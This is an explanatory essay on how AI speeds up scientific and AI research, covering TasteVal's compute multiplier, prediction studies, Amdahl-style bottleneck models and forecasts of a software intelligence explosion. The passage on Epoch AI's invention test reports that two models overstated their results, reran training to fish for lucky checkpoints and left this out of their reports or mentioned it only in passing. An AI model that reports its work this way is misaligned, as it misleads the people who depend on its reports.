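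Early results from clinical trials fit the same pattern. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that AI-discovered drug candidates that had completed trials by the end of 2023 had a success rate of 80% to 90% in phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical average of 40% to 65%. In phase II the rate was about 40%, similar to the historical average. This is what we would expect if AI had improved the molecules but not the choice of targets. But only about ten candidates had completed phase II, so a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

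AI has also chosen at least one target that looks promising in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to select the protein TNIK as a target for a lung-scarring disease, and then to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks it. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The trial was small and mainly tested safety. One success also can't show that AI picks targets better than people do, because we would need to know how many of its other targets failed.

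AI could plausibly help with assay choice by making assays faster to evaluate. Scannell and colleagues describe a checklist for judging how closely an animal model resembles a human disease. For Alzheimer's, an expert would need several weeks to adapt the checklist and then a week or two to apply it to each rodent model. Much of this work is reading papers, which language models do quickly. Companies often skip this evaluation. In a review of 28 documents prepared for first trials in people, fewer than a third tried to justify the choice of animal model.

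Researchers could test this idea on old drug programmes by giving an AI system descriptions of the assays used, asking it to estimate each one's predictive validity, and comparing the estimates with what later happened in patients. The system would have to work without knowing the outcomes, which is hard to ensure for famous drugs. Scannell and colleagues propose a similar test for human evaluators.

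Evaluating assays alone would not produce better ones. Scannell and Bosley suspect that the rate at which researchers create valid disease models may be the main limit on drug research. Companies have little incentive to pay for these models, because competitors can copy a target as soon as early trials show that it works. AI might make new models cheaper to develop, but competitors could still copy the targets.

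The argument for AI-directed automation is therefore weakest for diseases with poor laboratory models, where the old screening programmes also struggled. It is stronger where a quick test measures nearly the same property that people ultimately want. A laboratory looking for a conductive film, for instance, can measure the conductivity of every film it makes.

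## What has been measured in AI research itself

Research on AI models is a good place to measure the three routes separately because most of its experiments are computer runs. A researcher changes how a model learns, trains the model and scores it. Anyone with the same code can repeat the run. Its computing time is easy to count in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip people use to train AI. Two researchers can also have identical equipment and the same assistant, so that only their decisions differ.

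Many measurements of AI's effect on research don't separate choosing experiments, interpreting data and predicting results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Fable 5 may have suggested better changes, written code faster or interpreted the timings better, but the pilot's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

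### How TasteVal works

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, took coding out of the comparison. The model under test decides what to try and what the results mean, while a fixed coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the rest:

1. The model under test reads the task and describes an experiment in words. It can search the internet, but it can't write or run experiment code.
2. A monitor, which is also an AI model, rejects descriptions that are too vague. Otherwise the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself.
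3. The coding agent carries out the experiment on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU. It reports the numbers without explaining them or suggesting what to do next, and a second monitor checks that it has kept to this.
4. The model under test reads the report and a validation score, then proposes another experiment.
5. The run ends after 40 GPU-hours of experiments or 120 hours in total. The model names its best submission, and the final result is that submission's score on test data that the model has never seen.

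There are eight tasks, including choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can learn the answers in training, but they published one that they did not use. The task is to select the best text for training a small language model in nine languages, with a limit of 500 million tokens (pieces of words). Every language counts equally towards the score, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Equal shares would mean repeating every Zulu page more than four times. A researcher has to decide whether to do that or give some of Zulu's share to other languages, and which junk pages to throw out.

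For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, at least two on each task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each task is the best attempt among about three experts, whereas each model's figure is its average over six attempts.

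Splitting the work in two could have lowered the models' results, since they never see the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. Its results were almost the same as when it only proposed experiments, so the split does not seem to understate the models' ability by much.

### Counting taste in GPU-hours

The compute multiplier is the amount of computing an expert needs for experiments to reach a given score, divided by the amount the tested model needs to reach the same score. If an expert takes 40 GPU-hours to reach their final score and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. A model that takes 40 GPU-hours to reach a score the expert reached after 10 has a multiplier of 0.25.

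Jaffe and Sherburn combine attempts and tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. Their measure resembles the acceleration factor but counts computing time instead of experiments, which matters because experiments differ in size. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run and the best experts about 49, but some models pack several training runs into one experiment.

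The table shows some of the results. The last column compares final scores, regardless of how quickly the model reached them. On this scale, a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's solution scores 1.

| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
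| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 therefore needed less than half the experts' computing. It also cost $282 a run, including the GPU, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

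Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two trends are largely compatible, because progress on a task usually slows down as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert has a score of 91 after 20 GPU-hours and 100 after 40. A model whose score is always 10% higher passes 100 after 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is 2 although its final result is only 10% better. The compute multiplier is the relevant measure for a laboratory that wants the same result sooner, and the final score is the relevant one for a laboratory that wants the best result from a fixed budget. The models' advantage over the experts in final score is still small.

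The multiplier also applies only to experiments run one after another on one GPU, where each result can inform the next choice. A multiplier of 2 means the work takes half the time on the same hardware, not that it needs half as much hardware.

### Is it better selection or better interpretation?

TasteVal separates research decisions from coding, but its multiplier measures experiment selection and interpretation together. A model that picks good experiments but misreads half the results could get the same score as one that picks mediocre experiments and interprets every result correctly. Hiding or shuffling the reports, as researchers have done with gene-picking agents, would show how much the models gain from their results.

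Jaffe and Sherburn judged from the records of individual runs that the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. Training a model involves random choices, such as its starting values, that depend on a number called the seed, so two runs that differ only in the seed will get slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and then ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than the variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

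This habit can lead researchers to build on changes that do nothing. Suppose identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a researcher tries 20 changes that have no effect. The best of the 20 will still look about 0.9 points better than average, so the researcher may keep it and use it as the starting point for later experiments.

Fable 5.1 also tended to test several things in one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. It rarely stopped an experiment early because the idea looked bad, and the experts cancelled experiments more often. So the models' advantage probably does not come from analyzing each result more carefully. This evidence comes from reading transcripts, however, and the team gives no separate score for interpretation.

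Thinking for longer seems to help. Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium one and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version that could not sit idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens. This version often wrote down numerical predictions and the results that would make it stop an experiment, and it searched the literature more widely. It needed about 1.4 times less computing for experiments than the ordinary version at the highest setting, but the total cost of a run rose by 53%. The interval around the 1.4 figure is 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance.

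### Predicting results before running them

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, on 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. A model read the description of an experiment and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores, then predicted the new score. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run, so an error of 1 is as large as a typical change from one experiment to the next.

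Predicting that the score will stay the same as last time gives an average error of 0.61, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.56. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, which the team estimated by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, so their error is roughly 0.4. That may be accurate enough to rule out an experiment that would do much worse than the last one, but not to determine whether a small change helps, which is what researchers mostly want to know once a method works well.

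Prediction error has also fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year. At that rate, it would have fallen by only about 0.04 between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, while the compute multiplier rose eightfold. Better forecasts of scores therefore probably explain little of that rise, unless small gains in accuracy have large effects.

A forecast can save more work if it comes before anyone has started on an idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The two ideas might be different ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, for example. The researchers took ideas and results from conference papers and trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs. Using a tool that finds and summarises related papers, the trained model picked the better idea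 in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

The comparison with people is much smaller. On 45 pairs about language models, the system was right on 29 (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). Combining the answers of the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, gave 27 correct. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%, so it is not certain that it does better than experts, or even random guessing.

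Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time were right on only about half the questions. This score may understate their ability, because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. A model that answered at random would therefore score 25%, not 50%.

Published ideas are also an unusual sample, since researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old one. The team found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea won, so it had not simply learned to prefer new ones. They also tried it on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours testing each idea. If that accuracy holds up, a group that can test only one of two ideas would pick the better one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by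 tossing a coin. The system only predicted results and ran no experiments, though most groups would use it to decide what to run first.

### Research without a ready-made score

TasteVal's tasks are easy to score. After each experiment, the model gets a score, usually within ten minutes, on a validation measure that is nearly the same as the final test. In drug-screening terms, people have already chosen an assay with high predictive validity.

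In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data, so the models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring rule, so the lower figures underestimate how the models would compare with people working under the same conditions.

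This version comes closest to testing assay choice. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data was. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and the resulting scores often predicted the final score poorly.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to optimize. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in data that make a model unreliable. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to GPUs to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both,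 giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and needed human help only with a bug in the software that ran them. The original authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, found nothing, and moved on to something less interesting. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

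A weak test that finds nothing is poor evidence that an idea is wrong. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a test would detect the effect 30% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not (the numbers are invented). A negative result lowers the probability only to 42%. If the test could detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result would lower it to about 10%. The agents chose tests that were too weak, although more than half of their $3,000 was left at the end. They then misinterpreted the results by treating them as decisive. In one of the papers, an agent claimed after a few failed attempts at a detector that no such detector could work.

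The agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both papers were bad, so the reviewer may be able to recognise bad research, or it may reject every paper.

Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal, about level with the best experts, so the rejections do not show that it was bad at every kind of research decision. The two tests used different software and slightly different settings, but the most obvious difference is that only one gave the agent a reliable score after each experiment. An agent with such a score can keep whatever changes raise it. Without one, the agent has to decide what would count as evidence and when to give up, and those were the decisions that went wrong.

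Two papers support only limited conclusions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors had spent months on their work and used far more computing than the AI. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. When they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and again ran experiments that were too small.

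Some of this judgement may be trainable. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model trained to direct GPT-5.5 in reproducing a figure from a paper without seeing it. An AI judge graded whether each experiment tested the paper's claim, how closely the figure matched, and how sensibly Faraday used its time. On papers from sciences outside its training, Faraday scored 8% higher on average than GPT-5.5 working alone. Since GPT-5.5 wrote code in both cases, much of the gain probably came from better direction. However, the grade combines experimental design with interpretation, and reproducing a figure is easier than open-ended research because the paper supplies the hypothesis and the method.

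### Inventing a new method

Progress in AI partly depends on methods that nobody has tried. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the final submissions in TasteVal by originality. Weaker models mostly tuned existing recipes, while stronger ones combined several published methods or changed part of one. Every component in these submissions, and in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, was already in the literature.

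Like the models, the experts didn't invent anything on these tasks. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications of existing methods. Combining methods that already work may be a better use of 40 GPU-hours than trying to invent new ones.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models directly for an invention. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI used a method that people had recently published, and that neither model had seen, as the standard for comparison. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced that method for tasks such as coding, where the usual methods learn only from a score for each attempt. The published method also learns from feedback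 such as error messages, which explain why an attempt failed. It is itself an improvement in interpreting data, because it learns more from the same attempts.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the two methods were compared after similar amounts of time. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

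Both models overstated their results. When their ideas failed, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from during training). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. In TasteVal, by contrast, the models seldom repeated runs to measure how much scores vary. Both reports also described the models' methods at length without making clear that these had little effect or were not new. Anyone relying on the reports would have drawn the wrong conclusion from 3,000 GPU-hours of experiments, so people have to check the work, which takes up some of the time the AI saves.

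It is hard to say which route failed, because the models had to come up with the idea, write the code, choose the experiments and interpret the results. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in training, so they did not need to invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, and Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, which suggests that at least some of the difficulty lay in making the method work and deciding when to persist.

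The test also has no human team working under the same conditions. Owen and Bye compare the models with one published success, but many human attempts to develop a new method fail. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of the published method.

### Nobody has tested question choice

People supplied the research question in all of these tests. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had the most freedom, but even they received a question that experts already considered worth months of work. Jaffe and Sherburn say that TasteVal does not measure the ability to choose questions, which is part of research taste. Forecasts that extend TasteVal's trend to research as a whole have to assume that this ability improves at the same rate.

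A model's choice of research question is harder to test because a fair test would take years. Somebody would have to pursue both the question the model picked and the ones it passed over, then compare the results. Existing benchmarks use shortcuts, according to Jaffe and Sherburn. Some have models rank finished papers, and one checks whether a model's ideas resemble papers that later had a high impact. Another compares models' judgements of research proposals with those of experts, which can show that a model agrees with experts but not that either is right.

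## How gains on the three routes combine

If a laboratory needs half as many experiments and analyses its results twice as fast, it might work four times as fast or hardly any faster. Economists have two ways of describing how such gains combine. In one, the gains multiply, and in the other, the slowest step limits the overall speed.

### A product of four stages

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter called *AI in Science*, use the example of a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. They write the team's scientific productivity ω as

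ω = α × β × γ × δ

The first two factors measure how well the team comes up with research questions and combines existing knowledge into ideas, such as a family of molecules that probably contains a drug. γ is the chance that a tested molecule works, and δ is the number of tests a scientist runs per unit of time. Doubling any factor doubles productivity. If γ is 1%, the search takes 100 tests on average, or 20 days at five tests a day. Doubling either γ or δ cuts the search to 10 days.

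The stages match the routes only partly.

| Stage | Closest match |
|---|---|
| Question generation (α) | Question choice, often based on interpreting old data |
| Idea generation (β) | Question choice, based on interpreting the literature |
| Design generation (γ) | Condition choice, guided by prediction |
| Testing (δ) | Throughput |

Interpretation contributes to the first two stages but has no stage of its own. Agrawal and colleagues describe how Ludwig and Mullainathan started from the fact that a defendant's appearance predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and people who compared the images noticed that the altered faces were better groomed and fuller. These observations gave the researchers two new hypotheses to test, drawn from existing data.

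Every test result in the model is a definite success or failure, so there is nothing to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. The model also leaves out assay choice, since a molecule that passes the test counts as a success whether or not it would help a patient. A prediction can't replace a test in the model, because the search ends only when a test succeeds.

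The gains multiply partly because the team is assumed to always have enough scientists to run every necessary test, even if it comes up with a new question and a new idea in every period, so ideas never have to wait. In a laboratory with fully booked equipment, doubling the number of ideas would only lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

### When the slowest step dominates

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a formula in which waiting of this kind matters. It describes whole economies, but it also applies to the steps of a research project:

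Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is a "weak link", meaning that total output can't exceed the scarcest task's output even if the output of all the others is infinite.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in US private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. Better machines help less and less when people still do the remaining tasks at the old speed. In research, choosing the question might be one of those tasks. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices quickly, but people must still decide which hypothesis to test.

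### A 100-day project

Suppose a project takes 100 days: 10 to design the experiments, 70 to run them and 20 to analyse the results. Each step starts when the last one ends. This is the weak-links formula with σ = 0.5, which adds up the time each step takes. The table shows what happens if better selection cuts the number of experiments to a sixth, and if AI makes design and analysis instant. The cut to a sixth matches the median acceleration factor of 6 for selection algorithms.

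| Change | Design | Experiments | Analysis | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| A sixth of the experiments | 10 | 11.7 | 20 | 41.7 | 2.4 |
| Instant design and analysis | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Both | 0 | 11.7 | 0 | 11.7 | 8.6 |

One change saves 58 days and the other saves 30. These savings add up, leaving only 12 days of work. The combined speed-up is therefore much larger than the product of the separate speed-ups, 2.4 × 1.4, or about 3.4. The second change matters more once the first has removed most of the other work.

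Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. Blekhman applies this limit to literature review and hypothesis generation in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If these take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. That is right if AI produces the same hypotheses sooner. If it produces better hypotheses, the project may also need fewer experiments, which would save time in the other 95%.

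Which change helps more depends on how much of the project the experiments take up. The third column below uses an acceleration factor of 1.3, the figure from the few comparisons involving people.

| Experiments' share of the time | Speed-up from 6 times fewer experiments | From 1.3 times fewer | From instant design and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
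| 70% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

If better selection cuts experiment time by a factor of 6, it saves more time than instant design and analysis when experiments take up more than 55% of the project. With a factor of 1.3, experiments must take up more than 81%. So in a laboratory where good chemists already choose the experiments, instant design and analysis would shorten the 100-day project more than a selection algorithm would.

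The shares also help explain why AI has changed some fields sooner than others. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, contrasts a mathematical proof, which can be checked against formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which researchers have to test in a living system. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for different fields. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical stage could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. The scenarios rest on assumptions and are not forecasts.

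The slowest step matters even more if different people do each step. Suppose a laboratory has separate teams for design, experiments and analysis, all working on different projects at once. It finishes a project every 70 days because the experiments take that long. Instant design and analysis would shorten each project but wouldn't increase the number finished per year. Cutting the experiments to a sixth of their length would raise the rate only 3.5-fold, because analysis would then be the slowest step. At the original speeds, a design team that works continuously finishes seven designs in the time the experimenters need for one, so six join a queue.

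### Scientists' growing backlogs

Queues of this kind seem to be growing. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

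We would expect this if AI sped up the early steps more than the experiments. But the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, and they judged their own backlogs. A list of ideas can also grow because weak ideas have become easier to write down. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

How people use AI also fits the survey. According to the Korean summary of Anthropic's study, researchers used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing, and less for the tasks they considered most important, generating ideas and collecting data. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing make up more than half of the average scientist's research use of ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked it what to investigate. Once they were developing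 a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for criticism or refinements.

A longer backlog of hypotheses can be useful if the laboratory can tell which ones are good. Suppose it can test ten hypotheses a year, and its ranking of them has a correlation of 0.5 with their true value. The top ten from a list of 20 will be about 0.4 standard deviations better than average, and the top ten from a list of 100 will be about 0.9 better. If the ranking is no better than chance, the extra 80 hypotheses add nothing. Faster idea generation therefore makes good selection more valuable. However, Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift towards safer questions, so some scientists may be using their longer lists to avoid risk.

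### When savings overlap

Gains within the experimental step often multiply, because the step takes as many days as the number of runs divided by the runs per day. In the search through 1,000 catalyst recipes, better selection cut the number of recipes to 200, and better interpretation cut the runs per recipe from three to one. Together they would cut the total from 3,000 runs to 200, a 15-fold reduction. Adding a robot that works five times as fast would shorten the search from 100 days to 1.3.

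Selection and prediction don't combine this well. Selection alone reduced the search to 600 runs, and prediction alone reduced it to 660. If the two savings multiplied, about 130 runs would be enough. But both work by leaving most of the same 800 recipes untested, so their savings overlap. Prediction can still improve selection. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a researcher who can predict some results can skip those experiments and save the computing for ones whose results are uncertain. Prediction can also create new work. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Cavalli, which found that after AlphaFold came out, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions. This fits Hill and Stein's finding that experimenters kept measuring structures at the same rate.

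High throughput can also make selection less valuable. At 30 recipes a day, a laboratory needs about 33 days to run each of the 1,000 recipes once, and a sixfold gain in selection saves about 28 of those days. If the laboratory can run all 1,000 in a day, the same gain saves less than a day, although it still saves materials. Throughput reduces the value of selection in this way only when the laboratory can test a large share of the options. Chemists can choose from more than 10⁶⁰ possible compounds, and no robot will ever test a noticeable fraction of them. In searches that large, the gains from faster robots and better choices multiply, like γ and δ in the four-stage model.

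Over several projects, the choice of experiments can improve prediction by supplying better training data. Kavalsky and colleagues' algorithm did this by picking the materials for which its model's predictions were least certain. A search for the best recipe supplies less of this data, so a laboratory that wants a good catalyst now and a good model later may have to use some runs on recipes it expects to fail.

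### Can better choices make up for scarce computing?

The same question about bottlenecks is central to the dispute over whether AI could rapidly improve itself while the number of chips stays fixed. Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses Epoch AI's version of the argument that automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments. It is based on the formula

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is computing power, L is research labour and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. If K and L both equal 1 today and ρ is negative, unlimited labour can raise the pace only to 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

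Epoch AI used an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit progress to about six times today's speed. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit at roughly 2 to 100 times today's speed, and there is no limit if ρ is zero.

Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons:

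- The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. Applying them to a millionfold increase in labour is a huge extrapolation.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the typical one.
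- Researchers need experiments, and computing is only a means to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.
- Better researchers could design more informative experiments, run smaller ones and stop bad ones early.

The last reason relies on experiment selection, which matters so much because it can raise the maximum pace of research. In the formula, making each experiment more informative has the same effect as adding computing, whereas adding labour only moves the pace closer to the existing maximum. With a ρ of −0.4, doubling what researchers learn from each GPU-hour would raise the maximum from about 6 times today's pace to about 11 times.

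Another objection to the formula appears in a comment under Davidson's article. Because the formula treats labour and computing alike, it also implies that extra computing helps only up to a point if labour stays fixed. But the computing available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, far more than labour has, and it's hard to believe that nearly all of this growth was useless.

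However, even on his own estimates, Davidson may understate how soon the limit would matter. He argues that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. With a thousandfold increase, the formula gives a very fast pace for both values, but the pace is three times higher for a ρ of 0 (32 times today's) than for a ρ of −0.2 (about 10 times today's).

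Sceptics can reply that some methods work in small models but fail in big ones, so researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If each of these experiments uses 1% of a company's computing, the company can run at most 100 at a time, however efficient its algorithms become.

Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller runs. He adds that the world has enough chips to run fewer near-frontier experiments than it did ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but total computing also grew enormously over that period, so we can't infer from it what would happen if computing stopped growing.

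The disagreement is largely about assay choice. A small training run is a cheap assay for a method's performance at full size, and its value depends on its predictive validity. Suppose a company can afford either ten full-size runs or 1,000 small runs that each cost 1% as much, with each run testing a different method. By the formula used for drug screens, and assuming full-size runs are perfectly reliable, the small runs will find a better method if their validity is above about 0.47. Companies could estimate the validity of their small runs by checking their records for how the same methods ranked in small and large runs. Validity may differ between kinds of method, and methods that help only at large scale would be the hardest to find.

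Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, after accounting for limits on computing power. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, without new hardware. Effective training compute is a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

### What TasteVal's trend does to the AI Futures Model

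The AI Futures Model multiplies experiment throughput by research taste, so better taste can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. More capable AI has better taste, so it learns more from each experiment, and the resulting progress produces even more capable AI. But new ideas also become harder to find. If improvements in taste alone are fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

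The result depends heavily on how fast taste improves as AI becomes more capable. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose settings under which taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that rate with the trend in TasteVal since December 2025, a doubling every 4.6 points, and ran 10,000 simulations.

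| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Their estimate of 4.6 points suggests faster improvement than the 8 points Kokotajlo had assumed, but its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so it doesn't rule out 8.

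The calculation also assumes that the recent trend continues and that taste improves at the same rate on TasteVal and in real AI research, where companies run many large experiments in parallel. If the sceptics are right that only near-frontier experiments matter, skill at choosing small experiments might not carry over.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to an economic model of AI self-improvement by Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out research taste. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster research was too weak to sustain itself. Adding research taste makes the feedback self-sustaining across most of the range they consider plausible for how much progress speeds up when researchers improve, but only if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the feedback sustains itself only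 in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

The AI Futures calculation also holds only if question choice, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves as fast as experimental skill. Suppose taste consists of these two parts in equal measure, and only experimental skill improves, by a factor of eight. If the two parts multiply, taste also improves by a factor of eight. If they combine like the steps of the 100-day project, taste improves by a factor of less than 1.8, and no further gain in experimental skill could raise that above 2.
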